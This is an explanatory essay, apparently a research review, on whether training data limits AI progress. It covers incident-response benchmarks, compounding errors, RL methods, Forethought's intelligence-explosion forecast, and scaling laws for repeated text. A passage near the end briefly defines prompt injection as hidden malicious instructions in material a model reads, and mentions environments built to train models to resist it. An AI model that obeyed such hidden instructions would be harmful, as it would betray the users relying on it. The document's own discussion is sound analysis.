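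| Tool output | The log shows timeouts, and later the database shows every connection occupied | What the evidence looked like before anyone knew the answer |
| Recovery | The failures continue, so she gives up her theory and checks the database | When to abandon an idea, and where to look next |
| Timing | She waits a certain time before deciding that the reversal hasn't worked | How soon a change should take effect |
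| Outcome | The failures end, and the graphs stay normal | Whether the repair worked and lasted |

A small test suggests that this difference matters. In the AIOpsLab benchmark, researchers deliberately break software systems and ask an AI model to deal with the fault. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on 10 of the 13 tasks that asked for a repair, but on only 2 of the 13 that asked for the underlying cause. Yang and colleagues think the model recognised standard remedies, such as restarting a component or undoing an update, but could not reason its way to the cause.

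This result fits with the web having many remedies but almost no records of people working out a diagnosis. It also fits with finding a cause being harder than restarting a component. The test can't settle which explanation is right, since it used 13 tasks of each kind and a model about a year old.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a trajectory to keep. False starts seem valuable because they show how to recover from a mistake, but Yang and colleagues had a program remove retries and dead ends from the successful trajectories they used to train their diagnostic model. A model trained to copy every step of a muddled investigation may learn to work the same way. Trainers may therefore need to know which steps were mistakes, and a plain recording doesn't label them.

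Judging the steps takes a lot of work. *The Agentic Data Problem*, from the newsletter procurefyi, points out that a person rating a chatbot can pick the better of two answers, while a trajectory of 47 steps may need 47 separate judgements. Two competent people may also do the same task in completely different ways, and which way is better can depend on whether speed or safety matters more. Repeating the task to check is hard too, because websites and programs keep changing. Recording people's screens would therefore supply only part of the missing data.

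### The attempt to replace a server engineer

In May 2026 Asuka Zheng, an AI researcher, described a failed attempt to replace an engineer who handles server incidents. The project used two language models. One played the operator, who investigates the fault and issues commands, and the other played the system that responds to them. According to Zheng, the attempt failed because there were no records of whole incidents to learn from.

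Both models would need such records. The operator has to learn what an experienced engineer does after each new piece of evidence. The system has to produce what real servers would have returned, which may be harder. A model trained on the manuals can generate convincing log entries, but it may not correctly predict what a particular database does when a scheduled job takes the last free connection. If its predictions are wrong, the operator trains on faults that don't occur on real servers.

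Zheng also points out that the record of an incident shows only the path taken. In the checkout outage, the engineer reversed the update before she looked at the database. The record can't show whether checking the database first would have saved twenty minutes or whether restarting the servers would have made things worse. To learn which choice is best, a model needs data on what the other choices lead to. If an engineer has three reasonable options at each of ten decisions, there are 59,049 possible paths (3¹⁰), and even a perfect recording contains only one of them.

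Better record-keeping at a single company wouldn't provide many more incidents either. *A world model for operations* considers training directly on a company's past incidents. The records seem well suited to this because they can contain the logs, the engineer's actions and, once the review is finished, an agreed cause that can serve as the verifier. But a well-run service may have only a couple of dozen incidents worth reviewing in a year, and better engineering reduces that number.

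Across the whole industry, ten thousand services with two dozen serious incidents each would produce 240,000 records a year, a useful amount for fine-tuning. But those records belong to thousands of companies with different systems. Yang and colleagues, including Zheng, list restricted access to company data among the main obstacles to automating this work. They describe human incident records as a natural starting point for training, but used Claude's attempts on the benchmark as a substitute. So some of the data that Zheng found missing may exist in companies' private records, and developers might be able to buy it.

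Other information doesn't exist anywhere. In 2017 a mistyped command at Amazon's cloud division removed too many servers and brought down S3, its widely used storage service. According to *A world model for operations*, the failure spread through an undocumented connection between subsystems. A simulator built from everything the engineers had written down would have left out that connection. Asking them about their tacit knowledge wouldn't have revealed it either, if none of them knew about it.

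One failed project is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy. A better model or a simpler design might have succeeded with the same records, and mistakes by either of the two models could have caused the failure. Some companies also claim success at similar work. The investor Sequoia Capital reports that the start-up Traversal can diagnose incidents in two to four minutes with over 90% accuracy. That accuracy figure covers only incidents whose root cause is in the data, which could exclude many of the hardest ones.

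The project could also have failed for a reason that records wouldn't fix. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* describes how the facts change so quickly during an incident that an accurate summary is soon out of date. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Someone managing the response has to notice which colleagues are struggling and help them without being asked, but current AI tools mostly wait for a question. Models might learn to do this from better records of how teams work together, or doing it might require a differently designed product.

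Still, Zheng isn't alone in finding this work hard to automate. *A world model for operations* reports that in June 2026 the leading models solved fewer than half of the incident tasks in ITBench, a test from IBM. Some of the models that investigated most aggressively mistook the testers' fault-injection software for the cause of the fault. Zheng's case is most useful for explaining how records of a common job can be missing, but it doesn't show much about how many jobs have the same problem.

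### How small errors add up

The middle of a task matters because a long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, the model completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

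By the same arithmetic, a small improvement per step can make a large difference. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% per step increases the chance of completing fifty steps from 8% to about 61%. Depue similarly argues that an obscure data set that improves a model by only one percentage point can be worth a great deal if it lets the model do all of a job instead of 99% of it.

The sum changes if the model can recover from its mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the model notices and repairs. Only the unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the chance of success becomes:

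(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 5%, this gives the following results.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8% |
| Half | 78% | 28% |
| Four fifths | 90% | 61% |
| Nine tenths | 95% | 78% |

A model that makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors would finish a fifty-step task as often as one that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers. In practice it would do slightly worse, because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong. Some errors also can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential email to the wrong person. If 10% of the model's errors can't be repaired, it can finish at most about 78% of fifty-step tasks, however good it is at fixing its other errors.

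The best reason to want complete trajectories is that they show people noticing and correcting mistakes. Published results are mostly free of errors because the author corrected them first, so a model that learns only from results sees few examples of this. RL is another possible source, since a model makes its own mistakes there and can learn from what happens next, provided that someone has built an environment for it to practise in.

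The simple formula can also be far too pessimistic, because errors aren't fully independent. A model that gets every step right in 95% of its tasks and every step wrong in the other 5% has an average success rate of 95% per step, but it completes 95% of tasks whether they have ten steps or fifty. Real models fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. On AIOpsLab, Yang and colleagues found that 29 of the 86 tasks failed in every configuration they tried, and they traced some of these failures to missing knowledge about restoring access to a database. This pattern suggests gaps in coverage more than random errors.

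### How fast automation would go

Even if a machine's skill at a task depends on data about that task, automation need not move at a steady pace set by data collection. *Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), presents a mathematical model of an economy in which people or machines can do each task, and the task goes to whichever does it more cheaply. Whether a person or a machine does the task, doing it produces data that makes machines better at it.

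At first they assume that data about one task is useless for any other. The outcome then depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and η (eta), which measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. When σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually take over nearly every task. This happens because the economy can't do without the tasks that have little data, so it keeps doing them and data about them builds up.

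Automation can stall when σ is greater than 1/η, which means above 2 if η is 0.5. Investment then flows to tasks that already have plenty of data, which gives them still more, while the other tasks fall further behind and part of the economy may never be automated.

Even when automation does become complete, the last part is slow. In the version of the model with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law in time. For example, the share might halve whenever the elapsed time doubles. If it took twenty years to fall to 10%, it would take another twenty to reach 5% and forty more to reach 2.5%. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but at a higher cost than people.

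The result changes if data about one task helps with others. Farboodi and colleagues show that if a chain of such spillovers links every task to every other, automation eventually becomes complete, whatever σ and η are. A well-connected core of tasks may still be automated much faster than the rest for a long time. So the speed of automation depends heavily on how far skills spread between tasks, which Depue hardly discusses.

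The model also assumes that doing a task automatically produces useful data. Zheng's case suggests that it often doesn't, because engineers handle incidents every day but leave few complete records. If her experience is typical, automation will be slower than the model implies until companies start recording the work.

### Whether the argument mainly helps people who sell data

Many of the people who say that data is the bottleneck would profit if AI companies believed them. Roytburg reports that Ho made his comments about hard-to-check work the day after announcing a company that will sell RL data sets, and that its first products are for scientific reasoning and statistical analysis. Depue calls data-labelling companies an excellent investment for people who expect advanced AI.

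Ho's financial interest is a reason to give little weight to confident claims without measurements, such as the claim that accounting would match coding if it had the same data. It doesn't make his argument wrong, and he may have started the company because he believes what he says about the gap.

Farboodi and colleagues, who are academics, build their theory on the same idea, but their support is less independent than it looks. They start by assuming that machines need data about each task, and they refer readers to a statement of that view in a blog post by Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments.

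Buyers provide better evidence, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of data it has to pay for. It also asked contractors for real work despite the legal risk. An intellectual-property lawyer quoted by Liberal.gr warned that AI companies doing this rely on contractors to judge what is confidential. The purchases show that OpenAI thinks the data is worth having, but not that buying it would speed progress more than spending the same money on chips, as it should if data is the binding constraint.

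Total spending is also inconclusive. AI companies still spend far more on compute than the roughly $7 billion a year that Depue estimates they pay data vendors. This may be because compute matters more to them, or because the best data isn't for sale. A reader of Depue's essay argued that companies with valuable records would be foolish to give them to an AI developer, which could use them to teach the same skills to every competitor.

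## The view that better learning methods matter more than more data

People who hold the third view think data limits progress mainly because today's learning methods waste so much of it, and that better methods would make both the shortage of text and the missing records minor problems. AI models improved faster in the years when text was supposedly running out than in the years before.

### The record since 2024

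Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score over time across 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines with a bend in April 2024 fit the data better than one. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 after it. These estimates are rough, as the 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times and the bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

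The faster pace has continued. Epoch AI later used data up to September 2026 to compare reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, with other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found faster progress on three: the index itself, a combined mathematics score, and the length of the tasks that models can complete. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no change in pace. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program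 can check the answer, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The speed-up could also be partly an illusion. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. A rise from 120 to 130 may not equal a rise from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on the statistical model behind the scale. The post adds that agreeing measures may all share the same flaw. This is a good reason not to take the 15-point figure too literally. But even if progress only kept its old pace, the supposed shortage of text didn't visibly slow it.

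### How models improved without new text

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest how much a change of method can improve performance. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the same pretrained model as V3, so both learned from the same pretraining text. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. That difference is more than non-reasoning models gained in a typical year, and DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3.

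Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem 16 times, and a program finds that 4 of the answers are right. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the attempt's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong), m is the group's average score, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. In the example, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

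The method works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time. If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that RL began to work so well when it did because pretrained models had finally become good enough to earn some reward. He thinks much of that improvement came from better data.

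The record doesn't show that data was irrelevant, partly because the text hadn't run out. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for when it would run out was 2028, and DeepSeek more than doubled its training set between V3 and V4.

Developers also spent much more on other kinds of data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that their spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data, was taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Not all of that money came from leading AI developers or paid for expert work, but it suggests how much these developers rely on new tasks and examples.

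Progress might have been faster with more good text, as Forethought believes. The record is strong evidence that a shortage of text would not soon halt AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether it slowed progress.

### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that if a model can learn from its own attempts at maths problems, perhaps it can learn most other things the same way. Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They agree that developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and they think imitating people can't take a model far beyond what people already know. But an agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, and it can take on harder tasks as it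 improves.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so a program can check every step. It started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would act directly on the world, for example by running programs or operating laboratory instruments. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's sleep or a student's exam marks. It would also plan by predicting the effects of its actions, and wouldn't have to reason the way people do.

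The change in rewards matters most for the data question. If a person rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model learns to write recipes that look good to that person. If someone instead bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the model learns whether the recipe works, even if no cook would have thought of it and no one has recorded a similar one.

But an agent can only learn this way as fast as results come in. It can check many proofs in a day, while a medical treatment may take a year to show its effect. Mistakes can also be expensive. An agent that learned to run an online shop by trial and error would cause many outages like the one in the earlier example. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, while self-driving cars have taken decades because safety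 and practical problems slow each round of learning.

A good simulator would let an agent make mistakes safely, but building one can require the same records that Zheng couldn't find. So experience looks like a good substitute for human records where agents can practise easily and someone can measure the result, but elsewhere it is still mostly a research programme.

### Children and models

People learn from far fewer words than models do, which is the main reason to think better methods could greatly reduce the amount of data models need. Recordings of family life suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 100 million by their early teens. The table compares this with a keen adult reader and two models, counting each token as three quarters of a word.

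| Learner | Words heard or read | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by about age 13 | up to 100 million | 1 |
| Adult who reads two hours a day for 50 years | about 550 million | 5.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | about 25 trillion | 250,000 |

Forethought gives a similar figure, saying that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

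The comparison is a little unfair because a large model can answer many questions about law, medicine and programming and can write in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fairer test is to train a model on no more words than a child hears and see how much language it learns.

The BabyLM contests, which language researchers have run since 2023, test how well models can learn from limited text. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply text that includes plenty of transcribed speech and children's books, then test the models on grammar and language understanding. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best entries in the first contest used a redesigned model and beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easy text before hard text,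 but this mostly made little difference.

The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers also found that entries trained with more compute tended to score better. Teams could train on the same small text repeatedly, so some of the improvement came from extra compute rather than a better method. For 2025, the organisers limited training to ten passes over the text.

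These results suggest that a model can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But grammar is only a small part of what people want from a chatbot. A model can't learn contract law from text that never mentions it, and 100 million words leave out most subjects. The contests therefore provide much more evidence about learning efficiency than about how much text a useful assistant needs.

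A common objection is that children learn from much more than words. The other senses surely help, but it's doubtful that they explain most of the gap. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes at four bytes per token, so by this count the child has seen nearly as much data as the model. But one second of vision is usually much like the last, and children who are born blind still learn to speak well. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, teams could train models on images along with text, but none of the models trained this way beat the organisers' baselines.

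A stronger objection is that the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection behind a baby's brain could count as a kind of pretraining. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds no more than about 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. Evolution can't have stored much knowledge in so little space, especially as much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. It could have stored a good way of learning, which is what the optimists hope to build, though finding one could take a very long search, as it may have for evolution.

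Employers hire people who already have a general education, so what matters in practice is how much extra data a learner with that background needs for a new skill. According to Transformer, a teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars.

Models can already learn fairly efficiently from instructions and examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Forethought considers it much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to work over such long periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, introduced in July 2026, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it. The first results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience, which is consistent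 with Forethought's view.

### Forethought's case for a better algorithm

Forethought's September 2026 essay uses the gap between people and machines to make a forecast. It accepts that automating the whole economy with present methods would take an enormous amount of data, but it expects the methods to change first. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become as good as human researchers at improving AI.
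2. They improve AI software faster and faster, without needing many more chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.
3. Their research produces a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.
4. The method works for real jobs, although the systems developed it mostly on digital tasks.
5. Developers collect a modest amount of data about each job, and machines learn most jobs quickly.

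The fourth step seems to conflict with the well-known tendency of AI models to do badly at tasks unlike those they trained on. Forethought replies that a trained network and the algorithm that trained it are different things. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, though a network that has learned only chess can't play Go. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, was developed for text, but researchers now also use it for images, sound and robots. Similarly, people study string theory with learning abilities that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

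These examples make it plausible that a new algorithm would work in many fields, but the machine examples don't show that it would stay efficient across them. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to learn chess, and transformers also need huge amounts of data to learn from images. Forethought proposes a sensible test, in which developers work on a method using maths and coding problems and then see how well it learns things like World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software. Nobody can run this test properly until there is a method that learns as efficiently as humans do.

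The third step is the least certain. Forethought suggests that the automated researchers could improve training, extend in-context learning, make better use of synthetic data, or discover a completely new approach. It thinks some combination will work, since human brains already learn efficiently. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. Without that trend, it's hard to say whether automated researchers would need a few months or several decades to close the remaining gap.

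If the method existed, collecting the data would be quick. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. It is more concerned that companies would refuse to share their records, but expects most of them to make a deal eventually. Overall, it guesses that machines in competitive industries would learn most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

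### The two slowdowns Forethought expects

Forethought doesn't claim that data would have no effect. It expects two problems once AI systems start to overtake human researchers.

The first is the quality of the examples. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying increasingly skilled experts. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. These methods can only raise quality to the level of the best experts. To go further, an AI system has to make better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training its successor on the answer. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but it would take more compute.

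The second problem is the lack of writing about new techniques. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If an AI system invents something better, its successors will have only a few papers to learn from. A human expert might manage with those, but a model with poor sample efficiency would need many more examples, so developers would have to generate a large and varied collection for every important invention. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

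Forethought thinks these data problems would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. In its hypothetical example, getting from human-level AI to somewhat better AI would take four months, and reaching superintelligence would take one more. If the data problems made each step take 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half, so the second would still be much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

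This assumes that the problems slow every step by about the same proportion. They could instead get worse with each step, for instance if people and machines find work harder to check the further it goes beyond what experts understand. In Forethought's example, the second step would have to take six times as long as planned before progress stopped accelerating. That is a fair margin, but only because the example uses invented numbers in which progress would speed up fourfold without these problems.

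A more basic worry is that the argument may be circular. One reader commented that AI research may itself require efficient learning, because good researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, and at the frontier they must do so from very few examples. If so, automated researchers would need nearly human sample efficiency before they could discover how to achieve it. Forethought replies in part that AI systems could make up for learning less efficiently with their speed, their numbers and a lot of checking. But it concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the first step, automating AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but far less data on good research judgement.

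### What the sceptics say

Transformer's article reported the same dispute two months before the essay appeared. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, told Transformer that the need for data would slow the automation of AI research. That research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Researchers keep much of the necessary knowledge in their heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet.

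Reed doubts that an urgent effort to record people at work would solve this quickly. He thinks gathering enough material would take months even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud. The first attempt to train on it would probably fail, and developers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add several years. He also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new paradigms, but Forethought's argument depends on them doing this.

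Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for leading AI developers. He said a shortage of experts holds this work back. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and only a limited number of people are very good at such attacks. Recordings of experts at work are also usually too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre sells expert-made environments, so he has a financial interest in saying this, but his example is specific and he acknowledges that the situation could change.

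Many sceptics don't expect synthetic data to fill the gap either. They argue that a model can't produce realistic data about messy real-world settings until it has been trained on real data about them, which is what's missing. This may be too pessimistic, since a model could start with a few real examples and improve its simulations step by step. But that would take repeated contact with the real world, which is slow.

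Both sides broadly agree that human-level general intelligence will require new discoveries, but they disagree about how soon those discoveries will come. Optimists think the world could start to change within months of automating AI research, while sceptics expect it to take five or twenty years, or longer. None of the evidence that either side gave Transformer measures how much real-world data a future algorithm will need, which is the point in dispute.

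### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Forethought's forecast extrapolates a trend usually called algorithmic progress, which is the yearly reduction in the compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, models would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. It is hard to believe that changes in model design alone produced so large a gain.

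Millidge thinks most of the improvement came from data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from two years earlier, but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included a great deal of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions, all aimed at the skills that developers measure.

He admits that he is arguing from experience and suggests settling the matter by training old and new designs on both old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a very similar experiment. The researchers took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

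| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in compute for the same score | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Better model recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data helped about three times as much as better recipes. The two gains overlapped, since the combined improvement was 15 times, while multiplying them would give about 44 times.

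The experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models, but how well the result carries over to the largest ones is an open question. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a fifty-millionth of the compute in the large run from the first section. Leaving out bad text helps small models a lot because they have little capacity, while a large model can absorb more of everything. Many improvements in model design also save no compute in a small run but stop a large one from breaking down. The study covers only pretraining and leaves out both synthetic text and expert-written data.

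Another group traces much of the progress to algorithms that work better as training runs grow. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested many innovations and found that most saved only a little compute, by a factor that didn't grow with scale. Together, these saved less than tenfold. The largest gains came from a few changes whose savings grow with the size of the run. Epoch AI describes one of them, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶.

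The other big change came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who showed that developers should train smaller models on more text. So one of the two largest "algorithmic" improvements consisted of using more data. Together, the two changes account for most of an estimated 20,000-fold saving at 10²³ operations, though that figure was extrapolated by about five powers of ten from much smaller experiments. The MIT study also doesn't cover gains from better data, so it can't show that they were small.

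These findings weaken the claim that better methods can replace data, because much of what people counted as better methods was better data. Forethought finds this quite plausible, which is why it expects a slowdown once models pass the level of human experts. Millidge is more pessimistic and thinks that if developers need experts to demonstrate one skill after another, today's models still lack the core ability to learn that human-level AI would require. He is now slightly more inclined to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

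The findings also count against a simple forecast of running out of text. Most of the newer collections in the Patel site's study are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, so developers got much more out of largely the same web by extracting and filtering it better. The gains from filtering are limited because the stock of text is finite. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that automated researchers could do much of this work, since they would only have to train small models on different selections and compare the results.

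### Facts that nobody recorded

Depue's answer is his earlier point that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn facts that nobody recorded, and Reed says much the same about AI research. A clever learner can work out some missing facts from recorded ones, as an engineer can predict how a database will behave from its manual, but it can't work out facts like the undocumented link behind the Amazon outage.

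Better learning methods would still reduce how much data someone has to record. A company with a couple of dozen serious incidents a year has far too few to train a model with present methods, but a new engineer can learn a lot from them. If a model could learn as efficiently as the engineer, the records of those incidents might be enough.

A more efficient algorithm would help most with skills that people have recorded a few times, and much less with knowledge that no one has written down or discovered yet. Someone would first have to gather that knowledge, which can take a long time however well the AI learns. As Transformer points out, even a very advanced AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

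## How far the same text can be reused

Developers can get more from the text they have, without a better learning algorithm, by training on it again. Each extra pass over a data set, called an epoch, takes computing power but no new text, so compute can replace new text to a useful extent. About four passes work nearly as well as one pass over four times as much text. Later passes help less and less, and eventually they do harm.

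### The law for repeated text

The usual estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on web text, and some of the models saw the same text hundreds of times. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up all the passes gives D′, the amount of new text that would have been worth as much:

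D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes make R = 3. R* is a constant that the researchers estimated at 15.4 from their training runs. At that value, each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. D′ then replaces D in the scaling law.

For a developer with 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these values.

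| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent new tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 |
| 16 | 160 | 106 |
| 40 | 400 | 152 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 164 |

As the number of passes grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U(1 + R*), or 164 trillion tokens, which no amount of compute can exceed. With the scaling-law constants used earlier, four passes reduce the part of the loss caused by limited data by 38%, and unlimited passes reduce it by 64%.

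A direct comparison supports the figure for four passes. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model four times over 44 billion tokens and another of the same size once over 178 billion. The first model's loss on text it hadn't seen was only 0.5% higher. Gains from repetition continued until about 16 passes and then shrank quickly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise this result in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* by saying that gains end at about 40 passes.

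The ceiling is much less certain. The main version of Muennighoff and colleagues' formula discounts both repeated text and surplus parameters. They also tried a version that discounts only repeated text, which gave an R* of 2.9. Another version used the exact sum instead of the exponential approximation, and in that one each repeat was worth only about 1% less than the one before. The three versions fitted the training runs about equally well. For 10 trillion tokens, their estimates of the value of four passes range from 29 to 39 trillion, but their estimates of the ceiling range from 39 to 960 trillion.

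### Training with unlimited compute

According to the formula, extra passes can stop helping but never make a model worse. Real models can get worse, because a model that sees the same passages too often starts to memorise them and predicts new text less well, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including models trained for 44 passes. They left the overfitted runs they could identify out of the fit, because their formula cannot represent a rising loss.

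Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give. With ordinary settings, the loss fell over the first passes through the text and then rose. Larger models didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

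Much of the problem came from too little weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, more than 30 times as much. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, larger models were always better, though the best number of passes was still only 8 or 16.

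Averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order, gave a further improvement. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One possible reason is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, while separately trained models pick up different ones.

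The table shows how much extra text ordinary training would need to match each method. The limits are estimates for infinitely large models and infinitely many of them, so the last column is more reliable.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent amount of text, at the limit | Equivalent amount of text, for models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
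| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every model in it has to process every question. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models write new text, mixed this with the original text, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the result. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even when a single model of the same size wrote the new text, the model trained on the mixture ended up better than the one that wrote it. However, training on a model's output can also make models worse, as the next section explains.

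Kim and colleagues' largest claimed saving comes from mathematics. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on the full collection kept its original settings, while theirs adjusted its parameters after smaller batches of text. That change alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the saving comes from better settings rather than reuse.

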